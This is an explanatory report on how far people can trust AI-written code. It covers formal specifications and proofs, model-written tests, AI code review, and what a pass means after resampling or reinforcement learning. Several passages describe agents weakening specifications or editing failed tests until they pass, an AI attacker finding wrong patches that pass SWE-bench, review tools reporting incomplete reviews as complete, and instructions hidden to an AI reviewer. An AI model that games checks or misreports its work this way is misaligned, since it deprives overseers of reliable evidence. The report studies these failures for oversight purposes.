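A specification can also demand too little of the output. Suppose someone specifies a sorting program with this one postcondition:

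for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. There are no two positions to compare, so nothing is out of order, and the proof is valid. The specification also has to require the same elements as the input, and even that has a weak reading and a strong one. Jing and colleagues give an example of a sorting program that drops repeated values. These are the results for the input 3, 1, 3:

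| Output | In order | Same distinct values | Same values, equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the first and last conditions together rule out all the wrong outputs. The middle one is easy to choose by mistake. It is true of sorting, and the instructions for Maaz and colleagues' agent listed it as an example of a useful property, but the program that drops repeats would also satisfy it.

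The same problem occurs in less artificial specifications. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a small bank as an example. One specification is that creating an account that doesn't exist yet gives it a balance of zero. By itself, this would permit a program that also deletes every other account. *Vero* therefore places several specifications on each operation.

In a sample of tasks that models had solved, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models had met the specifications as written, sometimes with a trivial program. An agent could also weaken a specification, for example by replacing the postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies, but the benchmark's rules block this. A user who asks an agent for a proof needs the same protection, such as an automatic check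 that the final specification is identical to the approved one.

### What agents can prove

Agents have become much better at writing proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete success, on programming-contest problems. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tests agents on algorithms of various sizes. The table compares their results with those from the two earlier benchmarks.

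| Study | Agent receives | Agent produces | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025 | Specification | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Specifications for a whole project | Code and proof | 27 of 43 projects |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, October 2026 | Specification and code | Proof | All 1,007 problems |
| Li and Wang, November 2026 | Specification and code | Proof | 116 of 159 programs |

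The 2025 percentages count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The later results are for the best single agent, except those from Serbanuta and colleagues, who used only Claude Opus 5.5. Its median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The same model did worse in Li and Wang's experiment, where it proved 89% of the smaller programs and 50% of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. The theorems were often harder, and the model had only 100 tool calls per program. Serbanuta and colleagues gave their agents up to three hours per theorem and let them consult proofs the checker had already accepted. The gap therefore reflects both the difficulty of the theorems and the time allowed, so Li and Wang's 73% is probably not the most the model could do.

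Whole projects are harder because a change to one part can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* has 43 projects, ten of which no agent solved. An existing proof probably helps a great deal at this scale. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks, but people had already worked out what to prove about that compiler and how to prove it.

In every row of the table, the agent received a specification. VeriContest, the benchmark that Serbanuta and colleagues used, also measures how well models write their own specifications. On the first attempt, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program for 92% of the problems, an adequate specification for 48% and an accepted proof for 14%. With newer models and repeated feedback from the checker, proofs are no longer the obstacle. The checker can't give the same help with a specification, because it can't test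 whether the specification matches what the user wanted. Serbanuta and colleagues leave open how well their results apply to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

### Where a proof stops

A proof concerns a mathematical model of the program, which may differ from the program that runs. Li and Wang replaced floating-point arithmetic with exact fractions or real numbers because the tool that translated programs into Lean didn't support it. Floating-point arithmetic usually stores 0.1 only approximately, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3. A payroll script proved correct for exact numbers could therefore round someone's pay to the wrong cent. Li and Wang acknowledge this limit. They chose the simplification so that agents could concentrate on the algorithms.

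Other translations stay closer to the running program. In the one that Serbanuta and colleagues used, a whole number that grows too large for the computer causes an error in the Lean version too. They also ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases in total, and every output matched the original program's.

Assumptions about the surroundings can also fail. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reported finding bugs in verified systems where the proofs relied on assumptions about the real world. The payroll script relies on the timesheet file being complete and not being edited while the script runs. A proof about pay also doesn't cover who can open the output file, so the file would still be exposed. Ordinary tests are still worth running on verified code, particularly since Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) found in *AxDafny* that verification success and test performance measure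 different aspects of generated code.

### Choosing the statement

With a proof, the overseer checks the specification instead of the code, which is much less work when the specification is much simpler. Anyone can understand that a sorted list must be in order and contain each value as many times as the original did, while a fast sorting program may be hard to follow. But specifications are often long, and someone who can't read Python can't read a specification in Lean either. In Li and Wang's benchmark, specifications averaged 87 lines of Lean for programs that averaged 171 lines of Rust, and in one category they were longer than the programs.

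The agent can restate the specification in plain words, but it may restate the rule it meant to write instead of the one it wrote. Shukla and colleagues' testing agent lists its properties in ordinary language, so a reviewer can compare them with the request without reading code. This helps with missing or misunderstood rules if the reviewer can recognise them, but it doesn't establish that the formal properties match their plain-language descriptions.

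Some errors in a specification can be found automatically. *Vero* lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference code breaks it, and this exposed several errors that manual review had missed. The method works for specifications that contradict themselves or the reference code, but it wouldn't help with a mistaken daily overtime rule, which a program can follow. If the agent had based the specification, the code and the proof on that rule, all three would agree.

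For the payroll script, a formal specification of pay is hardly simpler than the code. With *h* for the week's total hours, it is:

pay = 20 × h + 10 × max(0, h − 40)

A proof would still confirm that the script applies this formula to every valid timesheet, but testing the script on past pay slips or a few thousand generated weeks would give the clerk most of the same assurance and be easier to understand. Proof is more worthwhile for code with a simple purpose and a complicated method, especially if a rare failure would be serious.

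The clerk can also test the specification before anyone writes a proof. Serbanuta and colleagues tested most of their specifications by running them on correct answers, which should be accepted, and altered answers, which should be rejected. The clerk could ask the agent to do the same, with $950 for the even week and $800 for the uneven week as correct answers, and $1,350 and $860 as wrong ones. A specification that counts overtime by the day would reject $800 and accept $860, so the clerk would see the mistake without reading any Lean.

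## Tests and reviews written by models

These checks work because the clerk calculated $950 and $800 from the overtime rule. Someone who can't write tests, or doesn't want to do the arithmetic, will ask the agent for the tests too. The agent then has to come up with an expected answer for every input.

The agent can take the test's expected answer from the code. If the script counts overtime by the day, the agent can run it on the week of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours, or just read the calculation, and write a test that expects the same result, $860. The agent can also take the answer from the request. If the clerk wrote only "pay time and a half for overtime" and the agent took that to mean hours above 8 in a day, it will probably read the sentence the same way when it writes the test. Either way, the script and the test agree on $860, and the agent reports that all tests pass.

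Hiding the code from the test writer prevents them from copying the code's answers into the test. But if the code is based on a misreading of the request, the test won't catch the mistake if the test writer misreads the request in the same way.

### The Luxembourg study

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often model-written tests catch faults in model-written code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four public benchmarks. Half of the requests were the original task descriptions, and the other half were versions with deliberate defects, such as missing or ambiguous details. The researchers ran each program and the benchmark's own solution on the same inputs, and counted the program as faulty if the outputs differed. They then narrowed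 down the faulty programs:

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Faulty programs found | 73,785 |
| Removed as easy, because more than a quarter of the tests triggered the fault | 43,272 |
| Left after this step | 30,513 |
| Kept, as each model's hardest fault on a task | 6,066 |

A model also wrote a large collection of tests. From this collection, the researchers repeatedly drew small sets of tests that matched its statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These sets triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the 6,066 faults respectively, but detected only 1% to 2%. When a set triggered a fault, its expected answers exposed the fault only about 3% to 6% of the time. The whole collection still detected only 3% to 8% of faults, depending on the benchmark.

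These rates describe the hardest mistakes. About 16% of all the faulty programs gave a wrong output on more than 99% of the tests, and the median faulty program gave one on about a third. If the tests had caught all the easy faults, they would have detected at least 59% of the faulty programs. Hamidi and colleagues did not measure how many of the easy faults the tests caught, so their study doesn't give an overall detection rate.

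Selecting faults that few inputs trigger lowers the triggering rate directly. It probably lowers detection too, because a model may also predict the wrong answer in the unusual cases where these programs fail. Some of the programs counted as faulty may also follow a reasonable reading of a defective request. If so, nobody could have worked out the benchmark's answer from the request alone.

The researchers then took tests that had triggered faults, removed the expected answers and asked a model to supply new ones from the task description, without showing it the code. For suites chosen by mutation score, fault detection rose by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The largest rise, from 1.0% to 28.6%, was for GPT-5-mini's faults on one benchmark. For suites chosen by coverage, detection did not change. The paper attributes the lack of change to the test inputs staying the same, but they stayed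 the same for all three kinds of suite, so it is unclear why the new answers helped only one.

### Hiding the code from the test writer

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), co-written by two members of the Luxembourg team, tested the order of work more directly. It used the same five models and easier faults, keeping programs that gave wrong answers on up to half of the reference tests and excluding any that crashed. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the conversation that already contained the faulty program, and about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone.

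The researchers also tried other ways of presenting the code. All of them worked less well than the description alone:

| What the test writer received or did | Detection compared with the description alone |
|---|---|
| Description and code | 13.2 points lower |
| Code only | 15.1 points lower |
| Summarised the code first | 15.5 points lower |
| Reasoned step by step about the code | 13.4 points lower |
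| Answered verification questions about its tests | 13.4 points lower |

Adding the description when a model could already see the code improved detection by only 1.9 points, so the model apparently relied mostly on the code. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when it had to answer verification questions. Tests written from the description often triggered fewer faults than the others, so their advantage probably came from better expected answers.

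On one benchmark, even tests written from three kinds of weakened description had fault detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than those of tests written from the code and the full description.

A software setting, as well as the choice of faults, may help explain why detection was so much lower in the larger study. Both teams used a test-writing tool that by default has the model correct tests that prove invalid when run. Konstantinou and colleagues limited these corrections to compile errors, while Hamidi and colleagues kept the default settings. If a model treats a failed test as invalid and changes it until it passes, the test can no longer expose the fault.

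In one experiment, models wrote more correct checks when they saw the faulty code, but perhaps only because more of their checks compiled. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni, 2026) gave two older models test inputs that triggered 36 real bugs in Java projects and asked them to write the missing check. They were right 41% of the time when they saw only the test, and 54% when they also saw the whole faulty class, a unit of code that groups related functions. The share of checks that compiled also rose, from 49% to 76%. If checks that didn't compile counted as wrong, about 83% of the compiled checks were right without the code and 70% with it.

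The code therefore seems to have helped mainly with writing valid Java. The models also had no task description, so the developers' comments in the class may have been the best description they had of what the program should do. A sensible compromise is to give the test writer the request, the documentation and the function names, but not the code inside the functions.

### Wrong expected answers

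Models are better at thinking of test inputs than at working out the correct outputs. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write tests from task descriptions and examined the faulty ones by hand. On six benchmarks, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input.

Liang and colleagues also compared the expected answers from two small models with the outputs of accepted contest programs. On the study's external set of problems, one model's answers matched 28% of the time and the other's 50%. The comparison included only inputs on which the accepted programs agreed, so disagreement among those programs can't explain the low rates. Both models are far smaller than the ones in a current coding agent, and contest answers are often harder to calculate than a week's pay.

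Some of these errors can be corrected. Huang and colleagues had four agents discuss each expected answer, each with a different role, such as checking unusual cases. A model then wrote its own program from the description, ran the tests against it and revised the tests that failed. With GPT-4.1 mini, this method got 57.7% of answers right on recent contest problems, compared with 46.3% for an earlier method that relied on discussion alone. However, if the same model writes both the tests and the program, it can misread the description the same way in both, and the error can remain after every round.

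Ma and Eisty (2026) studied a situation closer to the clerk's in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*. They took ten real bugs from a Java library and described the correct behaviour in ordinary language. Five models then wrote an oracle from each description without seeing the code or any worked examples. On average, the best model's oracles agreed with the researchers' own on 89% of test cases, and the weakest model's on 66%. Most models handled simple exceptions and lookup rules well but struggled with rules about how many digits a number can have before it needs a different type.

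This was a pilot, and it probably gave the models unusually good requirements. Ma and Eisty wrote them after seeing how the developers had fixed the bugs, so they knew which behaviour the description had to cover. A clerk who doesn't realise that "overtime" is ambiguous won't think to define it. Even at 89% accuracy, a list of 20 expected answers would contain about two errors, and someone would still have to find them.

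### Generated tests in real projects

Agents also write many tests that don't compare the output with anything. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files that five coding agents proposed to 2,807 open-source projects. They classed 80.2% of these changes as having no checks or only weak ones, such as confirming only that a function returned something.

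The 80.2% overstates the problem, because the researchers classified only the lines an agent had added. A change to an existing test file may rely on checks that were already there, and a test without any written check still fails if the program crashes. In new files, where the added lines are the whole file, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. All the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so newer agents may do better. But a check that counts as strong in this study can still require a wrong answer, such as $860 for the uneven week.

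Such a test can do harm later, when someone corrects the script. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed generated tests through the later history of three Python projects. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) and kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 each faulty change, and it wrote a test, revising it up to six times to make it pass.

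| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Test passed only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Same result on both | 80.5% | 89.2% | 78.4% |

The tests in the second row caught the fault, but a tool of this kind would normally discard them because it accepts only tests that pass on the current code. The researchers kept them for the measurement. The tests in the first row pass on the faulty code and fail once someone corrects it. In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test expected that error.

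Between 83% and 91% of these protective tests still enforced the faulty behavior at the end of the recorded history, in some cases after more than 40 further pull requests. Most of the others no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of the protected faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. The faults were artificial and the model was small, so the rates may differ when a current agent misunderstands a rule.

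If the clerk discovers the daily overtime mistake six months later and asks for weekly overtime, an agent told to keep every test passing could treat the old $860 test's failure as a new bug and restore the daily rule. The clerk should tell the agent that the rule has changed and ask it to list every test whose expected answer changes as a result.

### The dispute over human code review

Even if models can't be relied on to supply expected answers, they might still catch mistakes by reading the code. Reading could also expose problems that tests of pay can't, such as the pay file that anyone can open. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can already take over this work and that people no longer need to inspect most changes.

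Monperrus first cites studies at Microsoft, which found that reviewers mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change, and seldom find deep faults in its logic. Yet developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. An agent can read the whole project, run its tests and check every change at any hour. Monperrus also thinks that having people review AI-written code is the worst of both worlds, because agents produce more code than people can read carefully and reviewers end up approving whatever looks plausible and passes the tests.

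He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must take responsibility. For everything else, a separate agent would review the code and call in a person when it was uncertain. He acknowledges that this reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, and proposes using several reviewers based on different models. He also notes that someone could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code, a problem that has no complete solution.

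The paper contains no new measurements. Its main evidence of progress is the rise in SWE-bench scores, which measure how well models write patches, not how well they review them. The studies it cites on review by models are mostly from 2022 and 2023. Using different models may also help less than Monperrus hopes. In the experiment he ran with Ron and Baudry, faulty programs from different coding agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

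Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, agree that people can't read all this code, but object to letting the agent that wrote it supply the evidence that it works. An agent's tests become a target for it to satisfy, may rest on the same misreading as its code, and cover only what it thought of. Sion and April want a verifier that the building agent doesn't control. The verifier writes tests from the specification before seeing the code and keeps them hidden from the builder. When a test fails, the builder receives the input and the faulty behaviour, but not the test or a suggested repair. A person approves in advance what the verifier must demonstrate, and decides at the end whether the evidence is good enough.

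Both proposals involve a second agent, but they differ over whether its approval is enough to release a change. Monperrus would let the agent release routine changes, while Sion and April would have a person decide on every release by inspecting evidence instead of code. The reliability of that evidence depends on how often a reviewing agent misses faults or raises false alarms, and on whether human experts find anything the tests and agents have missed.

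On the last point, *The End of Code Review* probably underestimates the value of expert review for difficult code. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), AI agents wrote patches for bugs in the LLVM compiler, and an expert reviewed patches that had passed all the tests. The expert judged more than 60% of the best agent's passing patches invalid, so that agent had correctly fixed only 20.1% of the bugs. The agent used GPT-5, and a newer model would presumably write better patches. The experiment also didn't test whether an AI reviewer would have found the same errors.

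### What a second model finds

In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's answers. In 8 of 20 cases, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have substantially improved the answer. With so few cases, the true rate for this kind of work could be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

The pilot gives limited support to either side. The agents answered questions about an existing codebase without changing it, so no one measured whether the reviews improved any code. A Claude model judged which findings mattered. The researchers had no list of the errors in the answers, so when the reviewer found nothing important, the answer may have been good or the reviewer may have missed something.

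Xu and Chen found that their software had counted some failed reviews as complete. In one test, it accepted a favourable verdict from a reviewer that had received only 1% of the text. It also accepted verdicts from reviews that a user had cancelled or that had ended with an error. This problem would be easy to overlook in practice, because someone who sees "review complete" cannot easily tell whether the reviewer read the whole text.

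Letting the reviewer edit the code creates another risk. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewer could revise another model's solution to a programming problem:

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

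Both reviewers significantly improved Codex's drafts, while review by Codex made Claude's drafts significantly worse. The paper doesn't claim a reliable difference between the two mixed teams' final results. In one case, Codex replaced a working method in Claude's program with one that failed. A reviewer that only reports problems can't break a correct program itself, but the agent that wrote it might break it in response.

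### Misses and false alarms

Two larger experiments tested reviewers on code already known to be right or wrong, with very different results. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs. Half were wrong, and each of these had a correct counterpart written by the same model for the same request. Seven reviewers, including four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all OpenAI models including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs.

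The strict reviewers weren't much better at distinguishing right from wrong. A measure called Youden's *J* makes this visible:

J = P(rejected, given wrong) − P(rejected, given correct)

A reviewer that rejects programs at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. None of the ten models scored above 0.15.

The six reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) did far better. When asked only for a verdict, they accepted about 1.0% of wrong programs and rejected 10.6% of correct ones. The study re-examined a claim in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) that models often reject correct code. The average false rejection rate was 41.9% under the earlier study's scoring and fell to 10.6% after the new study audited the benchmarks. In a further comparison limited to correct programs, it was 3.7%, because many of the supposedly false rejections were of programs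 with real defects. Asking the reviewers for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict raised the audited rate to 16.0% and hardly changed how many wrong programs they accepted.

To see what these rates would mean for a user, suppose 20 out of 100 scripts are wrong. The first two rows show imaginary reviewers within the ranges from the first experiment, and the third uses the audited rates from the second:

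| Reviewer | Wrong scripts rejected | Correct scripts rejected | Wrong among accepted scripts | Wrong among rejected scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Strict | 60% | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| Audited benchmarks | 99% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 70% |

Approval from either of the first two reviewers is very weak evidence that a script is correct, since it lowers the chance that the script is wrong only from 20% to 17% or 18%. Approval from the third would be strong evidence.

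The difference is probably due to how much the reviewer knew about the task. Benchmark problems usually state the requirements in full, so a reviewer can check the code against them. The wrong programs in *BOBA* were written by models working from mistaken assumptions, and *BOBA* limits its conclusion to reviewers "with the information given here". A reviewer of the payroll code who is given the rule "overtime starts after 40 hours in a week" has a good chance of spotting the daily calculation, but may find nothing wrong with it if the request mentions overtime without defining it.

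This weakens Monperrus's argument especially for non-experts. In a firm with detailed requirements, an AI reviewer could be a good check on routine changes. But if a non-expert leaves a rule out of the request, every reviewer that depends on that request will lack the rule too, however many models are used.

### A fresh start with the same model

Sion and April tested part of their proposal on three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote tests for it. Other agents then wrote tests without access to the builder's conversation. To compare the tests, the researchers ran them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

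| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a new conversation, from the specification | 90.6% |
| The same model in a new conversation, from the specification and code | 93.7% |
| The same model in a new conversation, first without the code and then with it | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, first without the code and then with it | 85.1% |

Starting a new conversation made a measurable difference, even with the same model. Of the 46 faults, 11 were easier to detect with the most thorough set of tests from a new conversation, and one was easier to detect with the builder's tests. For instance, the builder correctly prevented a retried payment from going through twice if the user had logged in again in the meantime, but never tested this.

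Using a model from another company didn't improve detection, but the experiment compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. Seeing the code helped slightly in this study, whereas it hurt in the Luxembourg experiments. The builder's programs were all correct, so a test writer that copied their behaviour would have copied the right answers. For the same reason, the study can't measure how often a fresh verifier would catch a real mistake by the builder.

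The extra tests also produced false alarms. If every failure had counted, the most thorough set would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of the failures came from a fault in the researchers' software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. After correcting this, Sion and April still counted 8 blocked programs. Only 0.7% of the tests in this set checked for the wrong behaviour, but one such test is enough to block a release. Someone therefore has to examine each failure, and a user who can't judge the expected answer may give in to whichever agent argues more convincingly.

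A less expected benefit of having the verifier work from the specification alone was that it produced at least one open question in 91% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left some details undecided, and the verifier's questions covered several of them. When tests were written with the code in view from the start, none of the undecided details the researchers tracked came up as questions, perhaps because the code had already settled them.

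The payroll clerk can use a model in the same way, before any script exists. In a new conversation, the clerk gives it the written overtime rule and asks for 15 varied weeks of hours, the expected pay for each, and any questions the rule leaves open. The model may ask whether overtime depends on the day or the week, which the clerk can answer immediately. It may also suggest a week of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours, which the clerk might never have considered. The clerk should then work out the pay for each week without looking at the model's answers, because these models' strength is choosing useful inputs, and seeing a figure of $860 first could sway the clerk.

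## What a pass is worth after repeated attempts or training

Suppose the clerk has worked out the pay for those 15 weeks and the agent's script gets every one right. How much to trust the script depends partly on how the agent arrived at it. The agent may have written one script, or written twenty and handed over the only one that passed. The company that made the model may also have trained it by rewarding programs that pass tests.

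### The chance that a passing program is right

Let *p* be the share of an agent's attempts that are right, *s* the chance that a right program passes the tests, and *q* the chance that a wrong one passes. A share *ps* of all attempts are right and pass, and a share (1 − *p*)*q* are wrong and pass, so:

P(right, given a pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)q)

Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. The table shows the results of 2,000 attempts at an easy task and 2,000 at a hard one.

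| Share of attempts that are right | Right and pass | Wrong and pass | Chance that a passing program is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,140 | 160 | 88% |
| 5% | 95 | 380 | 20% |

The tests are equally good in both rows. On the hard task, only a fifth of the wrong programs pass, but there are so many wrong programs that the ones that pass outnumber the correct programs four to one.

Users seldom know any of these three numbers. A company that commissions hundreds of scripts could estimate them by having someone check a sample thoroughly, but a clerk with one script can't. The formula still helps show what makes a pass more or less convincing.

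### Trying again until something passes

On the hard task, 23.75% of attempts pass, whether the program is right or wrong. If an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7625¹⁰, or about 93%. A program that passes is still 20% likely to be right, because every attempt has the same chance of producing a right or wrong program. Ten attempts therefore end with a right program about 19% of the time and a wrong one about 75% of the time.

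Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many researchers hoped cheap models could match expensive ones by making more attempts. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the much larger set of tests that Liu and colleagues built. Some weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

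Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing programs were more often wrong the longer a model had been trying. This seems to contradict the calculation above, but that was for one task, and tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of 100 tasks are like the easy one and half are like the hard one. Most of the easy tasks pass early, so the later passes come mainly from hard tasks:

| First pass comes on attempt | Tasks | Chance that the program is right |
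|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 70% |
| 2 | 20 | 58% |
| 3 | 11 | 45% |
| 4 | 7 | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 27% |

When an agent should stop trying depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right program is worth 1 and a wrong one that passes is worth −*c*, using a passing program is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above *c* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, so in this example the agent should stop after two attempts. With *c* = 4 it is 80%, and even a pass on the first attempt isn't good enough. When Stroebl and colleagues set *c* to 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though they included no penalty for the attempts themselves. A user should ask how many attempts an agent made, and be more suspicious of a pass that came late.

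Independent checks help where further attempts don't, because each check a program passes multiplies the odds that it is right by *s*/*q*, which is 4.75 here. On the hard task, a program that passes one set of tests is 20% likely to be right, one that passes two is 54% likely, and one that passes three is 85% likely. But the checks must be able to catch different mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed verdicts from eight AI judges on wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely changed how often the final answer was right. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, it raised accuracy by as much as 4.8 percentage points.

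### Stronger models and the same tests

*q* depends on which model wrote the program as well as on the tests. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Wrong programs from weak models tend to fail immediately, while those from strong models often fail only in unusual cases.

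A passing program can still be more likely to be right if a strong model wrote it, because more of that model's programs are right to begin with. Suppose that every right program passes, and that the weak model's programs are right 10% of the time and the strong model's 85%. With the two measured values of *q*, a passing program is 88% likely to be right if the weak model wrote it and 95% likely if the strong one did. But the pass raised the odds that the program is right 67-fold for the weak model and only about threefold for the strong one. As agents improve, a fixed set of tests adds less to what the user could already guess from the agent's record.

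A coding agent usually reads the failed test and revises its program instead of making independent attempts. The revision can correct the mistake or merely produce the expected answer for that one input. Suppose revision on the hard task triples the share of correct programs to 15%, but 80% of the incorrect ones now pass. A passing program is then 17% likely to be correct, slightly less than before, even though the agent writes correct programs more often.

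Repeated revision exposes more of the gaps in a test suite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checking errors in training, describes an experiment in which an AI attacker deliberately looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% when it could revise. These figures measure how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass, not how often ordinary agents submit such patches, since ordinary agents aren't looking for them.

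Improvement over several rounds isn't always due to the feedback. Liang and colleagues had two small models write tests in three rounds. Between rounds, the models received either a record of which faulty programs each of their earlier inputs had caught or a scrambled version of that record. The share of faulty programs caught was between 0.5 percentage points lower and 2.0 points higher with accurate feedback than with scrambled feedback. The result may not carry over to larger models or to writing programs, but it is a good reason to compare revision with the same number of fresh attempts before crediting the feedback.

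### What 300 correct payslips establish

Tests can also give an upper limit on how often a program fails, if the inputs are a random sample of those it will receive in use. Suppose a script gets a share *f* of payslips wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen payslips are all right is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is known as the rule of three. If the clerk correctly works out 300 randomly chosen payslips by hand and finds no error in the script's results, the script's failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, meaning that a script with a higher failure rate would pass this check less than 5% of the time. The limit of 1.5 in 100,000 for the compiler that Regehr tested comes from the same calculation.

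A 1% limit still allows up to about 16 wrong payslips a year at a firm with 30 employees, which issues 1,560 weekly payslips over that time. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the clerk would have to work out 3,000 payslips by hand, far more than is reasonable.

Hand-picked tests are better at finding faults, but they give no such limit, because the share of them that fail has no fixed relation to the share of real payslips that would. If a clerk picked 300 weeks of five equal days, the daily overtime script would pass every test, even if a third of the firm's real weeks were uneven. If the clerk instead picked the strangest timesheets in the archive, the script might fail half the tests, though it gets nearly every ordinary week right.

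The rule also needs an oracle that flags every error. If the clerk's method would catch only half of the wrong payslips, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. If the method can't catch a certain mistake, the results give no upper limit on how often that mistake occurs. The sample comes from past weeks, so it doesn't cover a pay rule that takes effect next month.

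A pass is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. A script that gets 1% of payslips wrong has a 4.9% chance of getting all 300 payslips in the clerk's sample right. If the agent writes ten such scripts with unrelated faults and the clerk tries each on the same sample, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The clerk should therefore use one sample while the agent is still making changes, and draw a new one to test the finished script.

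### Training on pass or fail

Developers also use test results to train models, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, the model writes several programs for the same task, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes programs that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Over many tasks, this changes which programs the model tends to write.

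If errors in the tests are random, meaning that they depend only on whether a program is right and not on how it is written, the expected reward is:

E(reward) = s × P(right) + q × (1 − P(right)) = q + (s − q) × P(right)

With *s* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.75 × P(right). The 0.2 doesn't affect training, because subtracting the group's average removes it. That leaves the slope, *s* − *q*, which is the same quantity as Youden's *J* for the AI reviewers above. Random errors reduce the slope, but as long as right programs pass more often than wrong ones, the model gets more reward on average for right programs.

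Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this slope affects the speed of learning. In their simplified model, the share of right programs changes at this rate:

dp/dt = η × (s − q) / σ × p² × (1 − p)²

Here *η* is a constant that sets the size of the training steps and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if *s* is greater than *q*, stays the same if they are equal and gets worse if *s* is smaller. The rate is also zero when *p* is zero, so training can't improve a model that never writes a correct program for the task.

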